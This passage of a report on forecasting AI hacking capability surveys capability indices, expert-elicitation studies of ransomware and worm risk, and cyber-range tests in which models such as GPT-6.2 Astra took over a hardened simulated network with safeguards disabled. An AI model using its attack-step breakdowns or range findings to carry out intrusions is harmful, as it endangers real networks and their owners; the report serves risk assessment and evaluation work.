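To correct for faulty or impossible tasks, Epoch AI assumed that the highest achievable scores were 95% on CyberGym and 65% on ExploitGym, and rescaled the results. This changes the distances between models. If two models score 10% and 40% on ExploitGym and the slope is 1, the gap between them is 1.8 units on the raw scores and 2.2 units after the correction. A ceiling that is too low would therefore exaggerate the better model's lead.

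Epoch AI found that any ExploitGym ceiling of at least 50% gave similar results for the models available in June. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 42.4%, according to noze, which is 65% of Epoch AI's ceiling and 85% of a 50% ceiling. The choice of ceiling matters more as models get closer to the true ceiling.

The benchmarks also allow different numbers of attempts, from one to sixteen. An index can account for this if every model gets the same number of attempts on a given test, because extra attempts then make the test easier for every model and lower its estimated difficulty.

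If the conditions of a test change between models, the change appears in the index as a difference in ability. To avoid some of this, Epoch AI treated OpenAI's capture-the-flag results from before and after a change of set-up as two separate tests. It also used only runs with 100 million tokens for AISI's ranges, except for one old model that had stopped improving long before its token limit.

Three of the fifteen benchmarks have scores only from OpenAI's reports on its own models. These three help rank OpenAI's models against each other, but can't directly show whether Anthropic's are better. That comparison depends on the benchmarks that have scores for both companies' models.

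What counts as one benchmark also affects the result. The Rosetta Stone study points out that splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight. Epoch AI entered AISI's capture-the-flag tasks as four benchmarks, one for each level of difficulty, so this one suite has a large influence. But the index leaves out Mythos Preview's three completed attacks on "Cooling Tower", because AISI had not published the average number of steps.

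A July update, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), put GPT-5.6 Sol, like Mythos Preview, far above the earlier trend and described the two models as an apparent break in it. A second model from another developer makes it less likely that Mythos Preview was a lucky exception, but two models are too few to tell a single jump from a faster trend.

Epoch AI has since enlarged the index. The current version, described in *Domain-specific ECI*, adds 34 hacking benchmarks to those in the general index. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty and slope of every benchmark together, then keeps those values fixed and estimates each model's hacking ability from its hacking scores alone.

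Epoch AI scales the cyber index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, with the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 130 and GPT-5 at about 150. Forecasters can therefore use the index to spot a model that is unusually good at hacking, but not to tell whether hacking ability has grown faster than general ability over the long run.

### From release date to general ability to a hacking score

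When a hacking test has results for only a few models, a forecaster can also use results from tests of general ability, which cover many more models. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the best models' scores. Each method started from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two predicted the benchmark score directly, and the other four first predicted a measure of general ability, then used it to predict the score.

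They measured general ability in two ways. One was the rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The other was the first principal component of the models' benchmark scores, which is the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models.

For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

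| Method | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting from release date through the principal component worked best. The paper's forecasts nevertheless used Chatbot Arena ratings instead, because almost every leading model had one, while many lacked the necessary benchmark scores. The 1.3-point difference was small for a backtest with so few frontier models.

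The chosen method has two steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the ratings of the best models by release date.
2. Fit an S-curve that predicts the benchmark score from the rating, using all the tested models.

Combined, the two steps still give an S-curve over time, as a direct forecast does, but have the advantage of using data from more models. Models that never took the hacking test help determine the line in the first step, and models that never set a record help determine the curve in the second.

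The backtest was weak evidence of how well this method would work for hacking. Its six benchmarks mainly tested knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, whereas the forecasts were for tests in which models act over many steps. Some test periods were also only two months long, while the forecasts extended a year or more ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast Cybench scores for January 2026 of 55% with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best available one. The best reported score had already reached 82% in November 2025, on Anthropic's selection of the tasks. An S-curve through their forecasts of 66% for January and 90% for December 2026 reaches 82% in about July 2026, so models reached that score seven or eight months early. The simple-scaffold forecast is harder to judge because it also assumed a limit of two million tokens, and the high published scores came from other set-ups.

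Their 95% interval for the date of a 90% score began in April 2026. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), written testimony to the US Congress by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, reports that Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every Cybench task that month. The 90% score therefore came at the very start of the interval, or before it if another model had passed 90% earlier than April.

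The same method erred in the other direction for software engineering, predicting 87% on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026 with the best scaffolds. Meserole puts the leading models of early 2026 at around 80%. Both forecasts used the same trend in general ability, so faster general progress can't explain both errors. The second step, which predicts a particular test score from general ability, must have been wrong for at least one of them.

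The difference in scaffolds is a likely reason. On the software test, other teams had already worked hard to get the best out of each model, and the forecasts with simple and elaborate scaffolds were 33 points apart. On Cybench they were only 11 points apart, and Pimpale and colleagues attributed the smaller gap to much less effort of this kind. Better scaffolds could therefore raise Cybench scores above the forecast curve. The researchers also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had not accounted for models trained to reason at length before answering.

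Meserole calls the software forecast "largely on point" and argues that the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also in line with long-term trends. Epoch AI concluded a week later that Mythos Preview was well ahead of trend. Much of the disagreement arises because Meserole relied on software engineering scores and the growing number of previously unknown flaws that AI had found, whereas Epoch AI's index mostly covers developing exploits. Epoch AI has the stronger evidence on exploits because its tests measure that ability directly, but it was unsure how much of an advance Mythos Preview was at finding flaws.

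### When general ability is a poor guide to hacking

A forecaster who borrows from general ability assumes that hacking ability keeps the same relationship to it in future models. Statisticians combine two such sources of information by giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose that a few hacking tests put a new model at 160 on an index, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Its general ability is 154, and models' hacking ability usually differs from their general ability by about 3 points. Weighting each figure by one over its variance gives:

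(160/4² + 154/3²) / (1/4² + 1/3²) ≈ 156.2

Combining the benchmarks cuts the standard deviation from 4 to 2.4, so the estimate looks much more precise. But it also shrinks the model's apparent lead in hacking from 6 points to about 2, which at 14 points a year is a drop from five months of progress to two. If the lead was measurement error, the combined estimate is better. If the developer had trained the model specifically for hacking, borrowing from other benchmarks has hidden most of a real jump, which is what a safety team would most want to know about.

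For some models, general ability predicts hacking ability well. AISI placed the open-weight model GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. It also falls between them on Epoch AI's general index, where Opus 4.5 scores 150, GLM-5.2 scores 152, and Opus 4.6 scores 155.

The same forecaster would have misjudged GPT-5.6 Sol. Its general score of 161 was about two points below the trend for its release date, though the score's 90% interval included the trend, but its cyber index score was far above the trend. These figures don't show why. OpenAI may have trained the model more heavily on hacking, or general progress may have brought together several skills that exploits require.

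Mythos Preview's jump may partly reflect a gain in general capability, since Anthropic also saw faster progress on its own version of the general index. That version isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and has few scores linking the internal benchmarks to public ones, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*.

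Specialisation also appears outside hacking. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Anthropic's models did better on software tests than their general scores implied. The Rosetta Stone study found a similar pattern and suggested that companies might be concentrating on different skills.

An index could score each model on two or more hacking abilities, such as finding flaws and moving through a network. But each extra ability needs more data, and many models have results on only a few hacking tests. A simpler precaution is to estimate a model's hacking ability twice, once from hacking tests alone and once from those tests and its general ability together. If the gap between the two estimates is larger than is usual for other models, the forecaster should use the estimate from hacking tests alone and accept its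 wider interval.

### Can an index value represent a threshold?

An index has no natural zero or maximum, so a score of 165 does not by itself show what a model can do. Epoch AI calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves". Forecasters have to decide which score represents a capability threshold before they can forecast when AI will reach it.

A forecaster can translate the index into something more concrete, such as METR's time horizons. The Rosetta Stone study found that ability on its scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of those horizons. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. A forecaster who thinks a threshold requires week-long tasks could therefore look up the matching index value. But METR measured those horizons on software tasks rather than hacking tasks.

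A more basic objection is that calling a model a big leap requires a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree on a thermometer is the same change in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property.

The Rosetta Stone study partly supports the objection. It replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the line predicted held-out scores about as well. The two curves give different distances between models, especially near the ends of a test, and the data could not show which was right. The choice matters little for ranking models, but it matters more for a claim such as "seven months ahead", because Mythos Preview scored above all earlier models and Epoch AI had to extend the trend line to make the comparison. Stretching the top of the scale would bend that line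 and change the lead in months.

The scale is not entirely arbitrary, though. The scores follow a straight trend over time, although they were calculated without using dates. They also match time horizons, which METR derived from how long people take to complete tasks. For a forecast of a few months, a moderately uneven scale would probably cause less error than the small number of models.

Averaging can also hide a weakness that would make an autonomous attack fail, since such an attack needs every step to work. The Cyber Weapon Index from the consultancy Booz Allen is the plain average of two scores, one for finding flaws and one for progress through a whole attack. A model with scores of 90 and 10 would get the same 50 as a model with 50 on both, although only the second could get far into a network. Epoch AI's method accounts for the tests' difficulty, but it also lets strength in one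 area make up for weakness in another. An average over Irregular's short challenges would likewise hide how much worse GPT-6 Astra was at evading detection than at exploitation.

A forecaster can avoid some of this by using models that a company has already judged. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical but not GPT-5.6 Sol, so on an index of hacking ability, OpenAI's Critical threshold should lie above Sol's score and no higher than Astra's. The forecaster could then estimate when other developers' models, including open-weight ones, will enter that range.

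The range between Sol and Astra is wide. Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, a test with real systems as targets, while Sol solved 34. Placing Astra on the scale requires tests it has not mastered, and its 100% on ExploitBench sets no upper limit on its ability. FrontierCyber is better suited because Astra failed most of its challenges, but it can only link models that have taken it. Before OpenAI rated Astra, a forecaster had no upper end for the range and had to guess which index value OpenAI's experts would consider high enough.

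## What can expert judgement add to a trend line?

A trend line projects past scores forward, but it can't show whether the rate of progress is about to change, what a score means for a real attack, or what attackers will do with a new ability. Experts can estimate all three. Researchers make these estimates comparable by using expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical judgements and how uncertain each expert is about them.

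### How a panel arrives at a number

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes its usual form. Each expert reads the same briefing and gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and reasons, and the experts revise their estimates. This repeats until the estimates settle.

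SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, uses a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The experts meet to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. For example, an expert might estimate a probability of 40%, with 80% confidence that it lies between 20% and 70%.

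A question put to experts has to be precise enough that anyone can look up the answer, as with "Will a second developer announce by 31 December 2027 that one of its models has reached its highest cyber threshold?" The question "Will AI soon be able to break into hardened targets?" is too vague because it leaves open the date, which targets count, and who decides.

How researchers combine experts' forecasts can change the result. If three experts give probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 30% and the median is 20%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 26%.

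Once the outcome is known, researchers can score each forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Researchers need many questions to tell skill from luck.

Much of what a safety team wants to know can't be scored like this. Lorenz and Fritz point out that an attacker's chance of success against a given kind of target is a rate under stated assumptions, and the outcome of any one attack is compatible with many rates. The most researchers can do is test the experts on similar questions with known answers and perhaps give more weight to those who do well.

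### From a puzzle score to an attacker's chances

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to link test scores to a single step of an attack. In their scenario, a criminal group has deceived an employee of a large company and now needs working malware. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of getting it without AI at 25%.

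The experts looked at five Cybench puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest its AI could reliably solve. They thought the AI of early 2025 would raise the chance to 30–35%, and AI that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

Only seven of the twenty people invited to the panel answered every question, and they had just 15 minutes per puzzle, including discussion. Murray and colleagues excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question. The rest worked in two groups. Lorenz and Fritz report that the groups' average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points, which is more than the whole effect the experts attributed to the AI of the time.

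Claude Mythos Preview completed every Cybench task in April 2026, 13 months after the pilot, which met the condition for the experts' higher estimate. But because Cybench is saturated, forecasters can't use the experts' answers to distinguish between later models.

### One year of ransomware, with numbers

In December 2025, SaferAI published models of nine whole attacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assume that every step has to succeed.

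One of the nine risk models covers gangs of about ten people who steal and encrypt the data of firms with 75 to 250 employees, then demand a ransom. Without AI, the calculation goes as follows:

1. About 700 groups and individuals carry out attacks using rented ransomware. SaferAI assumed that 200 of these are gangs of the right size and that 40% of the gangs (80) target such firms. Of those, 40% (32) both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of the 32 get in through a software flaw, which leaves about 10 gangs.
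2. Each gang makes 200 attempts a year. This is a compromise between 150, based on staff time, 350, based on known successes, and 400, based on the income a gang needs.
3. The steps multiply to a 6.4% chance of success per attempt.
4. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000 on average. Recovery costs $650,000, and 30% of victims pay a ransom averaging $550,000.

The estimate is 128 successful attacks a year (10 × 200 × 6.4%). With damage rounded to $0.8 million per attack, they would cause about $102 million in damage a year.

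Publishing every number lets outsiders find exactly where they disagree, which is one of SaferAI's main arguments for the method. For example, the figures of 350 and 400 attempts both assume a success rate of about 10%. With the 6.4% used in the model, they would be about 550 and 625. If SaferAI had used 500 attempts instead of 200, the model's estimate of annual loss without any effect from AI would be $256 million.

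The experts then estimated how the factors would change if the gangs had unrestricted access to AI of increasing ability. SaferAI represented the AI's ability by the hardest task it could do on either Cybench or BountyBench (a test built on real software flaws). SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty, with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a workshop.

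This was too much work to repeat for nine risk models, so SaferAI had human experts estimate only the ransomware model. For the rest it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. SaferAI also had these simulated experts estimate the ransomware model, and the table shows their most likely values.

| Factor | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that can do all tasks in both tests |
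|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting data and disabling backups | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Remaining four steps together | 59% | 61% | 62% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
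| Average damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Product of the most likely values, per year | $102 million | $258 million | $590 million |

The increases in individual factors are small, but together they multiply the loss by about two and a half with the AI of late 2025, and by nearly six with AI that can do every task.

Multiplying the most likely values gives only a rough estimate, because it ignores the uncertainty in each factor. SaferAI instead used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each draw used values from only one expert, so that an optimist's figure for one step wasn't combined with a pessimist's for the next.

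The most likely annual loss in the simulation was $103 million with the AI of late 2025 and $196 million with AI that can do every task. The $102 million figure for losses without AI didn't come from a simulation, so the $1 million difference between it and the late-2025 figure doesn't measure how much AI adds. The 90% range is $9 million to $1.7 billion for the AI of late 2025 and $30 million to $2.9 billion for AI that can do every task. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

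### What attackers would do with the ability

The human experts who discussed the ransomware model considered factors that no hacking test measures. Some argued that AI would produce few new gangs, because the main obstacle to joining the business isn't technical. LockBit, once the leading ransomware service, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to pay a gang with a known name. Others expected newcomers to avoid such services by using old, freely available ransomware code.

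The experts agreed that AI could save a gang a lot of time, but some doubted that gangs would attempt many more attacks, because these would attract attention. They also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom. One argument was that older models improved at everything together, whereas newer training methods can produce a model that is excellent at programming but writes no better than before.

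The experts' estimates differed much more for quantities, such as the number of gangs, than for the chance of completing a step, and the differences over quantities grew as the AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%.

Some answers were probably mistakes. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average should usually have given wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some of these experts were probably overconfident.

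Anchoring is another risk, because people tend to stay close to the first number they see. SaferAI gave its reviewers a finished baseline to comment on, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this may have moved the reviewers' own estimates closer to it. They also used two test scores to represent "current" AI, and only one came from a model that was new at the time. The Cybench score came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the BountyBench score of 12.5% came from OpenAI's older o3 because the public leaderboard had no results for newer models.

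In an online discussion, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of its approach. Some experts had said that the task they were shown had little to do with the step they had to estimate. SaferAI plans to add cyber ranges and records of real incidents. A critic in the same discussion guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than building a risk model. Asking directly avoids multiplying errors, but it doesn't show which assumption caused a disagreement.

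### Repeated surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same groups repeatedly, in "waves" on different subjects. *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It also collected answers from 58 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions, and 1,022 members of the public.

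Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about cybercrime. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts of losses reported to the FBI in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans. The table compares these forecasts with a simple extrapolation of reported losses, which grew about 27% a year, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025.

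| Year | 2022–2025 growth continued | Experts, slow AI progress | Experts, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $27 billion | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $43 billion | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $87 billion | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts expected losses in 2031 to be 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, but even their rapid forecast for that year is below the simple extrapolation. They may have had good reasons to expect slower growth, since a trend through two points is weak evidence, but they may also have anchored on the latest figure. Their range of uncertainty still included the extrapolation, because they gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more in the rapid scenario.

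These forecasts are only loosely connected to cyber capability thresholds. The FBI's figure includes fraud, and many respondents expected deepfakes and personalised scam messages to drive the increase. Losses could therefore rise to $70 billion even if no AI could exploit a hardened target.

Another question in Wave 9, closer to the concern behind the thresholds, was how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians suggests a probability of roughly 16–18% by then.

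The same wave shows how much a question's wording matters. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count, because the models were already out. A forecaster who expected governments to step in soon was right in substance, but the suspension would not improve their score.

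LEAP's first report had a different problem with wording. The survey asked experts what share of the panel would choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030. Their average answer for "rapid" progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report after readers objected, according to a forum discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A single expert's forecast would therefore miss much of the uncertainty in the panel.

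### Separating the ability from its consequences

LEAP's scenarios and SaferAI's tasks both use conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if something else were true. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies them to worms, which are malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. Two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused billions of dollars of damage.

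The main obstacle to building another such worm is developing an exploit powerful enough to spread without anyone's help. In the study, cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records estimated what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such an exploit. In that scenario, their median probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

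A conditional forecast can be useful even if the forecasters misjudge current AI. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a similar study on biology, asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts had underestimated what AI could already do.

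Those experts would have underestimated the overall risk if they had been asked only for that, because their answer would have included their own outdated view of AI. They could leave testers to determine whether AI had reached a certain level when the question was how high the risk would be given that test result. A cyber panel could divide the work the same way, with testers reporting what a model can do and experts estimating what attackers would do with it. However, researchers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true.

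### Whom to ask

Cyber specialists know how attackers work and what stops them, AI specialists know how models are likely to change, and forecasters have practice turning vague evidence into probabilities. Few people have all three kinds of expertise. SaferAI needed people who knew both AI and cybersecurity, and only about one in five of those it approached took part. It brought in superforecasters to run the discussion. LEAP has many more participants, but its published breakdown of experts by profession has no separate group for cybersecurity.

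The surveys give little evidence that specialists and practised forecasters answer broad questions very differently. Their medians were 8 points apart on the LEAP question about a major AI-caused event, and the two groups gave similar answers in the biology study. The choice between them probably matters more for narrow questions. For example, a good generalist may not know that a ransomware service charges a deposit, and so could easily overestimate how many new gangs AI would create.

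A larger panel helps only to the extent that its members' errors are independent. Suppose that each of nine experts is typically wrong by 15 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the panel's average is typically wrong by 5 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they have all read the same briefing and news, the average is typically wrong by about 11 points, and no number of extra experts would bring that below 10. Asking for private estimates before the discussion preserves some independence, but can't remove errors that come from the shared briefing.

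### Estimating the chance of a trend break

METR's upper bound for OpenAI's models assumed no trend break. A panel of experts could estimate the probability of one. In the earlier example of six invented releases, the trend reached the threshold 20 months after the last release. Suppose a panel gives a 30% chance that the rate of progress will double, a 50% chance that it will stay the same and a 20% chance that it will halve. The threshold is then 10, 20 or 40 months away. The central date is still 20 months away, but a developer that needs a year to build safeguards now knows that it has an estimated 30% chance of being late.

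The SaferAI and worm studies didn't ask for such a probability, because they told the experts what the AI could do. LEAP comes closer. Its Wave 8 participants forecast progress on METR's time horizons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Other forecasters have predicted hacking scores directly, including respondents to a public AI Digest survey and forecasters working for Google DeepMind.

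Timing is a serious problem for any expert panel. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete grows by 56% to 80% during the study, so the experts' briefing is out of date before they finish. LEAP runs much more often, but Wave 8, published in June 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the summer of 2025.

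### Can language models replace the panel?

Language models can answer the same questions in far less time, and researchers can ask them again whenever a new model comes out. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. The human experts therefore predicted a much larger rise in total losses, in some cases more than ten times as large. The amounts in the ransomware table are probably lower than the human experts would estimate.

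The simulated experts also gave ranges that were too narrow, which distorted some of the other eight risk models. In two of them, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms, the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage. Part of this reduction was an artefact of the narrow ranges, though the simulated experts also argued that unreliable AI tools could hinder skilled attackers.

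SaferAI calculated the average of a quantity as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the lowest, most likely and highest numbers of attackers are 1, 10 and 40, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the range to 5–15, the average falls to 10, and expected damage falls by about a quarter.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' scores, and asked for the missing one. On three benchmarks, panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the other agents' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the panels did little better than chance, or worse.

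This is good evidence that language models can fill gaps in a table of scores. Forecasting a capability threshold is harder, because the next model will probably be better than any in the table. On CyberGym, the panels made their largest error when the hidden agent had outperformed all the others. The panels' ranges also contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's two human studies with simulated panels. On the pilot's questions, GPT-5.1 differed from one of the two human groups by 5 points on average, much less than the human groups differed from each other. On the ransomware questions, both simulated panels gave ransoms below the level without AI. Their written reasoning showed that this was because most of the simulated experts had multiplied the $550,000 ransom by the 30% chance of payment, although the question was about the ransom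 when a victim pays. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. With a human panel, finding and fixing this misunderstanding would have meant reconvening the experts.

Asking a language model to play different specialists adds little variety to its answers. In the first round, answers from the same model playing different specialists were 2.4 points apart on average, while answers from different models playing the same specialist were 4.8 points apart. After discussion, the gap between specialists shrank to 0.5 points and the gap between models barely changed. A researcher who wants a realistic range should therefore use several models and look at the answers they gave before seeing each other's.

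It is disputed whether AI can already match the best human forecasters. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them on its test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the summary made them sound more optimistic about AI than they were. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in human superforecasters, recommends combining them with AI. For cyber thresholds, simulated panels could update estimates after each release and flag badly worded questions, while human experts focus on the quantities where they and the panels disagree most, such as how many attackers would use a new ability.

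## Do test results show that a hardened target can be exploited?

Test results show that AI models can exploit some hardened targets. By December 2026, models had exploited previously unknown flaws in a current browser and in the core of an operating system, and had taken over a simulated company network with strong security controls. But none of these tests included security staff who were watching for an intruder and could respond.

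### Weakly defended networks

AISI's first two cyber ranges start the model inside a small, weakly defended network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes "The Last Ones" as a 32-step attack on a company and "Cooling Tower" as a simulation of an industrial control system. The table lists completed attacks on these two ranges and on Zero Energy, a harder range AISI built later.

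| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | None | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

The two older ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI doesn't penalize models for setting off alerts. A model that makes hundreds of easily detected attempts therefore scores as well as one that gets in undetected. Completing these ranges shows that a model can plan and sustain a long attack, but it provides very little evidence about hardened targets.

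Booz Allen tested separately whether AI models could get into a network and whether they could move around inside it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt when it started with a stolen employee login. It also took over the network when it started with no login, which no other model did, including GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the ranking of models no longer held once Booz Allen paired Claude Sonnet 5, which had come 15th of 18, with inexpensive attack software. A model may therefore fail a network test because of its scaffold, the software it runs with.

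### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Nobody planted a route to the goal. The aim was to test whether a model could discover one by itself, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

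The company's network has separate parts for ordinary office work, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrator accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that looks for attacks (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The models started with a connection to the network but no login. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research part and gave them no other guidance.

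GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

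AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. In those ranges, a model could succeed by recognising a planted weakness and applying a known method, so the difference may come from the test as well as the models.

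AISI's report also describes several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions.
- The protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated its alerts or tried to expel the intruder.
- AISI turned off a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well inside the simulation.
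- The machines lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services directly. AISI had intended them to break into the outer machines first.

The last two matter most to whether the target was hardened. A hardened target has current patches, but GPT-6.2 Astra attacked this one in November. The router error also removed what AISI had intended as the first stage of the attack, so Zero Energy provides less evidence about breaking in from outside than its designers intended. The models still had to defeat the inner protections, which were much stronger than anything in "The Last Ones".

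### From none to all in three months

The success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to 100% for GPT-6 Astra in September. These two results are almost useless for fitting a trend because forecasters usually work with the odds of success, which are zero when a model always fails and infinite when it always succeeds.

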